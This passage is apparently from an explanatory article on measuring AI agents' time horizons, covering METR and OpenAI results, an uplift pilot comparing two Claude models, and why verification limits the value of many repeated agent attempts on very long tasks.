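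Familiarity with the code could by itself explain the twelvefold gap between the two horizons at the 50% threshold, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, and a task that takes one of them two hours might take a contractor 10 to 36 hours. This doesn't show that familiarity is the cause, because OpenAI's tasks are probably also messier than METR's.

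A longer horizon doesn't save a proportional amount of someone's time either. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave people eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one well-defined task. A person working with an agent still has to decide what to try and check whether it worked, and a better agent shortens those parts of the job less than the rest.

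### Projects far beyond the horizon

Agents have also finished work that would take people much longer than 27 hours. The most extreme examples are in mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company's system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours would suggest a weaker ability, but OpenAI's claim covers only well-defined tasks and allows for human direction.

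These successes are less surprising given that an agent can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed at about 5% of tasks that take a person 1,070 hours, or more than six working months. If a user could run the agent 60 independent times on such a task and recognise a correct result, the chance of at least one success would be 95%.

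An agent's repeated runs at a task tend to succeed or fail together, so sixty attempts would help less than this calculation suggests. Nobody has measured the curve at 1,070 hours, either. But the calculation shows why checking matters so much. A program that verifies proofs can reject 59 bad ones with almost no effort, and it can also check each part of a long proof before the agent builds on it.

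Without a complete automatic check, people have to do more of the checking. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

No program can pick out the one good research plan or new evaluation from sixty attempts. Another model could try, but models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. A user would have to read all sixty, which could easily take longer than doing the task.
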